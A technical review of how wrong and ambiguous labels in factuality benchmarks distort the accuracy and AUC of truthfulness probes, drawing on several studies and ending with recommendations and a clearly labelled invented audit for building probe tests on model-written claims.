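*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in four datasets. Each example contains two texts and a label for whether the second is consistent with the first. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 relabelled 160 examples from each dataset, and two of the researchers re-examined the examples where the models disagreed with the original label.

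| Dataset | Agreement among the original annotators | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 (kappa) | 16.9% |
| Conversation replies | 0.70 (alpha, a relative of kappa) | 21.2% |
| Claims about Wikipedia | 0.71 (kappa) | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 94.7% (uncorrected for chance) | 6.2% |

The first three datasets have almost the same agreement, but their error rates range from 8% to 21%. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers did not check labels that the models agreed with.

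Paid crowd workers also judged 400 of the examples, three workers to each. Among the examples that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. But the workers' agreement meant very little. If each had called examples consistent at random 69% of the time, all three would have agreed on 36% of the examples, and the real workers agreed on 41%. The judges in the 2023 test were far more careful, so the 37.9% shows that unanimous verdicts can be wrong but doesn't estimate how often they were wrong about OPT's sentences.

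### Wrong and ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for both wrong and ambiguous labels in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item has a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Before the search, a language model had removed about 42% of the candidate items because their statements were ambiguous or impossible to check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." The search then had three steps:

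1. Four language models judged every item. For 40% of the items, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Another language model checked whether the reasoning behind each disputed verdict was complete, coherent and sound. It passed 344 items on all three counts.
3. Two of the researchers examined each of these items. If both accepted the model's reasoning and saw nothing debatable, they counted the label as wrong. If both rejected the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, they counted it as the model's error. They classed the rest as ambiguous.

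The two researchers' first answers agreed on only 52.4% of the items, so they reviewed many again to correct their own mistakes. After this review, they counted 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749 items), 159 ambiguous items (9.1%) and 68 errors by the models. When a model disputed a label with plausible reasoning, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of the 159 items | Example |
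|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | An important phrase is vague or has two readings |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The annotator has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3 and the statement says 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

"Contextual" here means that the document leaves something out or only hints at it. The first filter had already removed many context-dependent statements, so these shares don't show how common such statements are in free text. The linguistic group combines vague statements with ambiguous ones.

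Seo and colleagues then removed the ambiguous items, corrected the wrong labels and ranked nine models again by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The table shows the five models that ranked highest before the changes.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
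| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues find it odd that Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 on the ambiguous items, above the much stronger o1. They suspect that the benchmarks differ in how they label such cases. How the items were selected probably matters more, because an item could enter the ambiguous group only if a strong model had disputed its label. Other strong models would tend to dispute the same labels and so score far below guessing.

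The same selection may favour language models in the new ranking, because every corrected label was one that a language model had disagreed with. Seo and colleagues left the four models used in the search out of the ranking, but this removes only part of any bias, because models often agree with one another. Any wrong label that all four models accepted is still in the data, so the 6.7% is a minimum for this collection. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the combined 16% to the full benchmarks, because of the filtering and sampling.

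### What random labelling errors do to a score

Let a be the probe's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. Assume that a label is equally likely to be wrong whether the probe is right or wrong about the statement. The probe matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1).

For a = 0.90 and e = 0.10, this gives 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.82.

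| True accuracy | Measured, 5% of labels wrong | Measured, 10% wrong | Measured, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59% | 58% | 56% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Random labelling errors lower a good probe's measured accuracy more than a poor one's, and they don't lower the accuracy of a probe that guesses. If the measured accuracy is m and the share of wrong labels is e, the true accuracy is a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e). Servedio and colleagues measured at most 59% average accuracy on the models' TriviaQA answers. If 10% of their labels were wrong at random, the true figure would be at most 61%, and if 20% were wrong, it would be at most 65%. Nearly a third of the labels would have to be wrong for a probe with 75% accuracy to score 59%, so random labelling errors are a poor explanation for that result.

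AUC follows a similar rule. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give a result that implies

measured AUC = ½ + (π − π′)(true AUC − ½).

Here π is the share of statements labelled true that are true, and π′ is the share of statements labelled false that are true. If a test has equal numbers of true and false statements, and each label is wrong with probability e, then π = 1 − e and π′ = e. The formula becomes AUC − e(2 × AUC − 1), the same as for accuracy, so an AUC of 0.90 also falls to 0.82 when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

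Labelling errors lower AUC much more when one kind of statement is rare. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 statements are true and annotators get 5% of each kind wrong. They label 95 of the true statements and 45 of the false ones as true, so only 68% of the statements labelled true are actually true. A probe that would have an AUC of 0.90 with correct labels then scores 0.77, compared with 0.86 in a balanced test. The same errors lower an accuracy of 90% only to 86%.

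Labelling errors pull AUC towards 0.5 even when they are independent of the method being tested. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) finds that random errors alone bias AUC. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call AUC "unbiased" in this case in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, but their derivation contains the same pull towards 0.5. The ranking of probes is more reliable than the scores, because these errors shrink every probe's lead over 0.5 by the same factor, so the better probe still scores higher on a large enough test.

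### Could wrong labels explain the 2023 result?

Azaria and Mitchell did not estimate how many of their labels were wrong, but GPT-4's answers give a limit if its errors were independent of the judges'. Let g be GPT-4's error rate. GPT-4 and a label differ when exactly one of them is wrong. They differed on 15.6% of the sentences, so

0.156 = e + g(1 − 2e).

If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the last term can't be negative, so e is at most 15.6%. It reaches that limit only if GPT-4 made no mistakes.

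Azaria and Mitchell had expected OPT's sentences to score about as well as template statements about cities, on which the layer 28 probe reached 77%. If 15.6% of the labels were wrong at random, a probe with 77% accuracy would score about 69%. The probe scored 64%. The table repeats the calculation for layer 20 and for the average across template topics.

| Layer | Template statements used for comparison | Accuracy on them | Lowered by 15.6% wrong labels | Observed on OPT's sentences | Wrong labels needed to explain the drop |
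|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Cities | 77.3% | 68.8% | 63.6% | 25% |
| 28 | All topics | 65.1% | 60.4% | 63.6% | 5% |
| 20 | Cities | 81.3% | 71.5% | 60.3% | 34% |
| 20 | All topics | 71.0% | 64.4% | 60.3% | 25% |

How much labelling errors explain depends on the score we expected from the probe. Layer 28 scores slightly below its average across topics, and wrong labels on only 5% of the sentences would explain that drop. Compared with its score on cities, even the maximum error rate leaves 5 points unexplained. Chance could explain those points, since they are less than two standard errors with 245 sentences. At layer 20, the same comparison leaves 11 points unexplained, which is too much for chance.

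The maximum is also unrealistic, because GPT-4 surely made some mistakes. In Nahum and colleagues' data, the label was wrong in 46% of the cases where the models disagreed with it. If the same held for the 38 or so sentences on which GPT-4 and the judges differed, about 7% of the labels would be wrong, and a probe with a true accuracy of 77% would score about 73%. This is a rough estimate, because Nahum and colleagues' data come from a different task, checking one text against another.

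The 15.6% limit doesn't hold if GPT-4 and the judges make the same mistakes. With only two possible labels, two wrong verdicts on a sentence always match, so they count as agreement. The sentence about Lima's sunshine could be an example, if OPT was writing about winter and GPT-4 called the sentence false, as the judges did.

GPT-4 was probably trained on many pages like those the judges found, so a false claim that is common online could mislead both. For labelling errors to explain the drop from cities at layer 28, the judges would have to be wrong every time GPT-4 disagreed with them, and they and GPT-4 would have to make the same mistake on at least another 23 sentences. That seems like a lot of errors for short factual sentences that three people looked up.

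### When the probe shares the annotators' mistakes

Let s be the share of statements on which the label and the probe are both wrong. Whatever the pattern of errors,

measured accuracy = a − e + 2s.

Suppose a probe classifies 75 of 100 statements correctly. Its 25 errors include 10 plausible falsehoods that it classifies as true. The annotators believe the same 10 falsehoods and label the other 90 statements correctly. The probe then matches the labels on those 75 statements and on the 10 shared errors, so its measured accuracy is 85%.

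| Where the 10 wrong labels fall | s | Measured accuracy (true accuracy 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| All on statements the probe gets right | 0 | 65% |
| At random | 2.5% | 70% |
| All on statements the probe gets wrong | 10% | 85% |

A better probe might correctly reject those 10 falsehoods and otherwise behave the same. It would be right about 85 statements but score only 75%, because the labels are wrong for 10 of them. The test therefore ranks the two probes in the wrong order, and an experimenter who used it to choose a probe would pick the one that classifies plausible falsehoods as true.

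Nahum and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on other examples from the four datasets with the original labels. When they corrected the test labels, its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.80, its accuracy fell from 76% to 73%, and its rank among nine models fell from second to eighth. They had changed 84 of the 640 labels, so DeBERTa must have matched the wrong label on about 52 of these and the corrected label on only 32. If its errors had been unrelated to the annotators', it would have matched about 23 of the wrong labels. It had apparently learned to make some of the same mistakes as the annotators.

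The same corrections raised GPT-4's AUC from 0.81 to 0.93, but part of that gain comes from the correction method, because GPT-4 had helped choose which labels to recheck.

Shared errors can also come from the length of an answer. Santilli and colleagues tested eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty about its own answers. They labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer in seven ways. Some measures of word overlap tend to mark long answers wrong, and some uncertainty methods give long answers a high uncertainty. With labels from those overlap measures, counting the words or characters in an answer worked about as well as several of the uncertainty methods. When a language model judged the answers instead, counting performed worst.

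A classifier that sees only the text can help detect such problems. *PARALLAX* (2026) treats a hallucination detector's AUC above 0.85 as suspect if a baseline using surface text comes within 0.05 of it. It also shuffles the labels to check that AUC drops to about 0.5. That check can't detect shared errors, because shuffling breaks the link between scores and labels whether it comes from truth or from a common mistake.

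Some shared errors don't change the average score. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers labelling errors that become more common near the boundary between two classes, and calls this a reasonable model of human annotators. Suppose a probe is right about 85% of 80 clear statements and guesses on 20 borderline ones, so its true accuracy is 78%. If the annotators get 6 of the borderline statements wrong, the probe still scores 78% on average, because a guess matches a wrong label as often as a right one. The formula for random errors would predict 75%.

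### When a language model supplies the labels

In one of several checks on Claude Sonnet 4's entity labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person independently label 50 entities. The person agreed with Claude on 84% of them, with a wide 95% interval of about 74% to 94% because the sample was small. The person could also be wrong, so the figure measures agreement, not accuracy.

Obeso and colleagues also tested Claude on passages with known errors. A language model rewrote Wikipedia text as conversation, then changed details such as dates and quantities. Across 100 passages, Claude found 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked. The researchers warn that this test may overstate Claude's accuracy, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than most of what a model writes.

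The 175 planted errors that Claude missed do not count towards a probe's AUC, because the AUC covers only labelled entities and Claude never picked these errors out. Claude correctly labelled every entity it did pick out that contained a planted error. Most of the wrong labels in the score should therefore be false alarms, meaning correct details that Claude marked as hallucinated.

The AUC formula shows how much these false alarms could lower the score. If half the entities were actually hallucinated, and 15.8% of the rest were randomly mislabelled as hallucinated, a probe with a true AUC of 0.93 would score 0.87. That is the linear probe's score on the 70B model's LongFact answers. If only a fifth were hallucinated, even a perfect probe could score no more than 0.81. A score of 0.87 would then mean that false alarms were rarer than in the planted-error test, or that the probe tended to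 flag the same entities wrongly.

The labelling rules make it quite likely that the probes and the labels share errors. An entity counted as hallucinated even when Claude answered only "Insufficient Information", and Claude was instructed to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims. A true but obscure detail could therefore be labelled "hallucinated", and a probe that responded to obscurity would be scored as correct for flagging it. The probes had also been trained on Claude's labels, much as DeBERTa had been trained on the original annotators' labels.

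When the stronger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probes' AUCs rose by about 0.01. This suggests that few results depended on errors particular to Sonnet, but two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes. The probes' high scores on TriviaQA are a more independent check, because those labels are based on known answers instead of a web search. However, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which left out the uncertain cases that are probably hardest for a probe.

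### Are human and model judges misled by plausible text?

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested how well five automatic judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, could tell whether a document supports a claim. They sorted the claims by how many of their two-word sequences also appeared in the document. In summaries and long answers, the judges detected only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording was closest to the document's. The judges also rejected too many supported claims that used different words. Plausibility can mislead a judge in the same way, though it is a different cue from closeness to a source, because a small error is easy to miss in a sentence that otherwise looks right.

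Two judges with similar accuracy can disagree about which claims are wrong. The best two in this study averaged 77.4% and 76.2% accuracy across the 14 datasets, but on 5 of them, fewer than half of the claims that either judge flagged as wrong were flagged by both. Replacing one judge with the other could therefore change many of the labels, and possibly which probe does best.

People also seem to overlook errors more often than they imagine them. By majority vote, Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers called 76% of the examples consistent, while about 37% of the full set of 640 were consistent according to the original labels. The two researchers who rechecked the labels also missed errors, but less often than the crowd workers. When they discussed their disagreements, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had spotted a problem the other had missed.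 But inattention could explain these results just as well as the plausibility of the texts. To separate the two, someone would have to rate how plausible each text seems before the annotators check it.

Better models make fewer mistakes as judges. In Seo and colleagues' corrected data, o1 reached a macro F1 of 88.7 when the prompt included nine worked examples, and the much stronger models released since then probably do better. But the remaining errors may still be correlated with a probe's. A strong judge that can search the web will catch most careless falsehoods, so the falsehoods it still accepts are likely to be plausible and widely repeated, and these are also the most likely to fool a probe.

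## How should a test on model-written statements be built and reported?

A sound test keeps two versions of every claim. The probe runs on the tokens the model originally wrote, while annotators check a rewritten version that makes sense on its own. Claims that nobody can label true or false should stay in the test, and the report should include the probe's scores on them. Leaving them out can make a probe look much more useful than it is. In the invented audit below, 85% of the claims the probe classifies as true are true when the unclear claims are left out, but only 57% are known to be true when they are included.

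### Sampling the text

The answers should come from the same model, kinds of prompt and sampling settings as the text the probe will later check, because all three affect the number and kind of errors. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compared biographies written by three systems with Wikipedia. The share of ChatGPT's facts that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the start. A test built from famous subjects or opening sentences would therefore contain too few errors. ChatGPT also declined to write 14% of the biographies, and a high refusal rate can make the remaining text look more accurate.

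Obeso and colleagues asked for as many specific details as possible and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0.1. Their results may not carry over to a chatbot that gives short answers at a higher temperature. The experimenter should save the exact prompt and tokens so that a later run can reproduce the activations.

### Splitting answers into claims

A whole sentence often can't be given a single label. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method, FActScore, has a language model break the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. People then correct this list and check each fact, or a language model checks the facts automatically.

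Min and colleagues report that the automatic score can come within 2 percentage points of the human one. A probe test needs the individual labels to be right, and a close average is weak evidence of that because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Someone who labelled ChatGPT's facts by tossing a coin would get a score of about 50%, only 8 points from the human score of 58%. As a checker, ChatGPT was better at judging single facts than a smaller model whose average scores were often closer to the human ones.

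SAFE, a later method, reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, then replaces vague references and removes irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracts opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". It also split one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Splitting like this would add easy true claims to a probe test and count the same information several times.

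Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. It processes each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, to replace pronouns with what they refer to. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. But Song and colleagues had asked them to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. They had also skipped SAFE's step for removing irrelevant claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure of factual accuracy.

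Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared several methods on the same 396 chatbot answers. These included Claimify, which they developed, and DnD, which splits and rewrites in a single step. The table shows four kinds of error.

| Method | Claims the answer doesn't support | Verifiable details missed | Unverifiable details included | Verdict changes with full context |
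|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 3.4% | 12.6% | 73.8% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 0.8% | 43.9% | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 7.8% | 80.5% | 13.0% |
| Claimify | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 11.5% |

For the last column, a language model added all the missing context it could find to each claim. An automatic checker then searched Google for both versions and gave each a verdict. With every method, about one claim in eight got a different verdict once the context was added. Some of these changes may come only from different search results, but the rate is high enough that annotators should always see the original answer as well as the extracted claim.

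For a probe test, missing a verifiable detail is worse than including an opinion. An annotator can quickly label an opinion "not checkable", but a missed detail never enters the test, and the missed details may be unusually hard. VeriScore's 44% is therefore a bigger problem here than SAFE's 74%. Claimify seems the best compromise, although its designers ran the comparison and used GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to judge them. When they checked samples by hand, they agreed with most of GPT-4o's judgments.

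Some claims should not be split into parts. Song and colleagues give the example of a karate title that "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. An annotator could confirm both the title and the reputation without confirming that the title strengthened the reputation.

After splitting each answer into claims, the experimenter should draw a few at random from each answer to check. Checking every claim takes too long, since ChatGPT's biographies averaged 35 facts each. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes for each of their disputed items. At that pace, two annotators who both checked the same 400 claims would spend a total of 53 hours.

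### Rewriting a claim without losing its tokens

An annotator can't check "She won a medal there in 1986" without knowing who "she" is, and even a name may not be enough if several people share it. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) tested three ways of rewriting claims from biographies of people with shared names. The first was a simple prompt asking a model to make the claim stand alone, and the second was a prompt from SAFE. In the third, the paper's own "molecular" method, the model first decides whether a name is ambiguous, then adds a detail that identifies the right person.

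An automatic checker compared 726 claims with the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the name. A verdict of "supported" counted as correct only if it relied on the right person's page. The researchers also examined 25 rewritten claims from each method by hand.

| Version of the claim | Average length | Correct verdicts | Still ambiguous | Contains unneeded detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 7.6 words | 68.7% | – | – |
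| Simple prompt | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 28% | 56% |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Molecular | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 24% | 24% |

Rewriting made the verdicts more accurate, but even then the checker classified at most 39% of unsupported claims correctly.

Unneeded detail can also make a label wrong. Suppose a model correctly writes that an album came out in 2018, but the rewritten claim wrongly calls it a compilation album. The annotator will mark the claim false even though the date is right. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett found unneeded details that could change a verdict in 1.7% of claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% of those rewritten with the simple prompt.

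Rewriting causes a different problem if the probe reads the new sentence. That sentence may be twice as long, and another model has chosen some of its words, so its activations are no longer those the original model computed as it wrote. The rewriter might also correct an error, so that the probe reads a true sentence where the original model wrote a false one. None of these studies measured how much rewriting changes a probe's score.

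The test should record which tokens in the answer each claim came from. Suppose a model writes, "Lima is the capital of Peru. It has about ten million people." The annotator sees a rewritten claim, "It [Lima, Peru] has about ten million people". The probe reads the activations at "people" in the original answer, where the first sentence is still part of the context. Claimify uses brackets in this way to mark information that the sentence itself does not state, so the annotator can see what the rewriter added. The rewriter should add only information from the prompt and the answer.

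A claim's words may be scattered across a sentence, so the experimenter also needs a rule for which token the probe reads, such as the last one that belongs to the claim. The experimenter should fix this rule before looking at any scores. Running the probe on the original and rewritten versions of perhaps 50 claims would show how much the rewriting affects the scores.

Entity labels avoid part of this problem because a name or date is a continuous piece of the answer. Obeso and colleagues discarded any labelled entity that did not exactly match the original text. In one set of answers, the median labelled entity was five tokens long. The annotator still needs the context, since a real date can be the wrong date for an event. Entity labels are also poorly suited to false relationships between real entities. For these, the annotating model sometimes labelled a longer phrase, such as "elected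 to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", which brings back some of the difficulty of labelling claims.

### Labelling the claims

Annotators need more than two labels, because a forced choice turns borderline claims into arbitrary errors.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | The evidence supports every part of the claim | "Lima is the capital of Peru." |
| False | The evidence contradicts at least one part | "Lima is the capital of Chile." |
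| Context-dependent | The answer leaves out a time, place or reference that could change the verdict | "Unemployment is rising", with no country or date |
| Unclear | The wording is vague or has several readings, and they lead to different verdicts | "Cusco is a large city." |
| Not checkable | It is an opinion or advice, or a search finds no decisive evidence | "Lima has the best food in South America." |

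If the rest of the answer supplies the missing date or place, the annotator should use it to label the claim true or false. If a claim is not checkable, the annotator should also note whether it is an opinion or lacks evidence, since better evidence could settle only a claim that lacks it.

Finding no evidence for a claim is different from finding evidence against it. Song and colleagues' annotators checked 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported" for later experiments. That may be reasonable for a score that measures support, but the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims in the merged group. If an experimenter relabelled the whole group "false", a probe could score well by detecting claims that are hard to look up.

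Missing evidence sometimes justifies the label "false". Min and colleagues counted a claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* as an error because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. Her absence would be quite strong evidence if the film's page had a full cast list. They treated a claim that an actor had donated to charity the same way, but a biography could easily leave out a donation. Annotators should use "false" only when the source would almost certainly mention the fact if it were true.

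Claimify can help find unclear wording. It labels a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" if readers would probably not agree on its meaning even with the context, then drops the whole sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurate these labels are. For a probe test, it is safer to keep the sentence and have a person check the label.

A second annotator should see the claim, the original answer and the evidence, but not the first annotator's verdict. Seeing the verdict would make agreement too easy, while sharing the evidence ensures that both judge the same material. Three of Song and colleagues' annotators worked this way on 50 claims, and all three agreed on 82% of them. Misleading evidence can still fool both annotators, so the second should search for new evidence from scratch on some claims. A third person can settle disagreements, but the results should include the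 agreement rate from before that step.

Practice also helps annotators agree. Metropolitansky and Larson used three annotators to decide which sentences contained factual claims. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

Simple automatic labels can produce a false result. Villuri and colleagues labelled conclusions that models had written. Keyword matching marked 15.7% as correct, but two language models applying a strict standard marked only 5.5% as correct. The keyword labels partly reflected an answer's wording, so a probe that detected wording could appear to detect correctness, even on new types of problem.

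### Setting the threshold

The experimenter should set the threshold using separate answers, written to different prompts from those in the test. Splitting individual claims at random could put claims from the same answer in both the threshold-setting data and the test data, so the threshold would be fitted partly to the test material.

The separate answers should still use the same prompt format. Villuri and colleagues adjusted the threshold for a small model's yes-or-no verdicts, choosing it on 29 types of logic problem and testing it on a thirtieth. Averaged over all 30 types, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. When they applied a threshold chosen with one prompt wording to a different wording, accuracy ranged from 63% to 83%, depending on how similarly the two wordings shifted the model's scores.

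### Controls

Researchers should score each claim with the probe and with three simpler methods: a text-only classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, the perplexity of the claim's tokens, and the model's own answer when asked whether the claim is true.

| Control | If it does as well as the probe | If it does much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | Wording alone could explain the probe's score | The activations add information that this classifier couldn't get from the words |
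| Perplexity | The probe may only measure how expected the text is | Likelihood alone doesn't explain the score |
| Asking the model | The probe adds little to what the model can already report | The activations contain information that the model's answer doesn't show |

On the long answers in Obeso and colleagues' LongFact test, token perplexity reached an AUC of 0.76 with the 8B model and 0.71 with the 70B model, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for their linear probes. Asking the models whether a sentence contained a hallucination gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. These AUCs are less directly comparable with those of the probes, which judged entities rather than sentences.

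How an experimenter asks the model can decide the result. Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered "YES" every time, but the gap between its internal scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.89, not far below the probe's 0.96. With an 8B model, the gap had an AUC of 0.98 and the probe 0.99. A fair comparison should therefore use both scores whenever they are available.

The fourth control changes the claims by pairing a true and a false claim about the same fact to which the model assigns about the same likelihood. The experimenter looks for these pairs by sampling several answers to each prompt. Servedio and colleagues used the model's perplexity in a similar way to choose plausible false statements for their templates. If the probe still scores the true claim higher in most pairs, likelihood and the difficulty of the question can't explain the result. If it scores the true claim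 higher only half the time, it probably relied on likelihood or difficulty. Perplexity only measures how likely a claim is under the model, so matching claims by how plausible people find them would take separate ratings.

### An invented audit of 400 claims

Suppose a model writes 40 answers and an experimenter draws ten claims from each. Annotators label all 400 claims, and the experimenter sets the probe's threshold using 20 other answers.

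| Label | Claims | Probe calls true | Share called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| False | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Context-dependent | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Unclear | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Not checkable | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| **Total** | **400** | **279** | **70%** |

The test computes accuracy and AUC on only the 280 clear claims, those labelled true or false, and excludes the other 30%. The probe classifies 160 true claims and 52 false ones correctly, so its accuracy is 212/280 = 76%. Its AUC is 0.81.

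Calling every clear claim true would give 71% accuracy. The probe is right on 52 claims that this baseline gets wrong and wrong on 40 that it gets right, a net gain of 12. Chance could easily produce a gain of that size across 92 disagreements. The AUC is much further from chance level, so the probe ranks claims usefully, even though classifying them at this threshold is barely more accurate than calling them all true.

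The intervals have to allow for claims from the same answer being related. If the model misunderstands a topic, for example, the probe may get several claims wrong together. A common approximation is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

Here p is the probe's accuracy, n is the number of clear claims, and m is the average number of those claims per answer. The correlation between the probe's results on claims in the same answer is ρ, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the probe gets either every claim in an answer right or every claim wrong.

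In the audit, m is 280/40 = 7. If ρ is 0.2, the second square root is √2.2 ≈ 1.48, and the standard error rises from 2.6 to 3.8 points. The 95% interval for accuracy then widens from 71%–81% to 68%–83%. The 280 claims estimate accuracy only as precisely as 127 independent ones would. Drawing four claims from each of 100 answers would have required labeling the same number of claims and narrowed the interval to about 70%–82%.

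Resampling whole answers gives an interval for AUC without an estimate of ρ. The experimenter draws 40 answers at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps every claim from each, and calculates the AUC. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Villuri and colleagues resampled whole types of logic problem 2,000 times. If related claims widen the error for AUC as much as they do for accuracy, the interval in the audit is about 0.73 to 0.88.

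Suppose the controls reach AUCs of 0.68 for the text-only classifier, 0.66 for perplexity and 0.75 for asking the model. Asking the model comes close enough to the probe's 0.81 that the experimenter should use resampling to check the difference before claiming that the activations add anything.

Suppose also that extra answers to the same prompts provide 60 matched pairs, each about a different fact. The true claim gets the higher probe score in 42 pairs, or 70%, with an interval of about 58% to 82% if the pairs are independent. The probe seems to detect more than how plausible the model finds a claim. The 70% is lower than the 81% in the main test, perhaps because plausibility or the difficulty of the questions helped the probe there, but with only 60 pairs the difference could be chance.

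### How exclusions can flatter a probe

Someone using the probe in the audit would see 279 claims classified as true. Of these, 188 have a clear label, and 160 of those (85%) are true. The other 91 have no clear label, so only 57% of the 279 are known to be true. The probe classifies 76% of all claims without a clear label as true, almost as high a share as for true claims. Reporting only the claims with clear labels would hide the last two figures.

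Excluding claims can also raise the accuracy itself. Suppose the two annotators at first disagreed on 40 of the 280 clear claims, a third person settled them, and the probe classifies 20 of those 40 correctly. If the experimenter had dropped the 40 claims instead, accuracy would have risen from 76% to 192/240 = 80% with no change to the probe. The same effect probably contributed to the higher scores that models got after Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous items, since at least one strong model had disputed the label of each removed item.

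The labels should be final before anyone sees a probe score, and every probe in a comparison should be tested on the same claims. Experimenters are most tempted to relabel claims once they know the scores. An experimenter could probably find 20 claims with slightly vague wording among the probe's 68 errors. Relabelling those as "unclear" and excluding them would raise accuracy from 212/280 = 76% to 212/260 = 82%. Some of the correctly classified claims are surely just as vague, but nobody would have a reason to recheck them.
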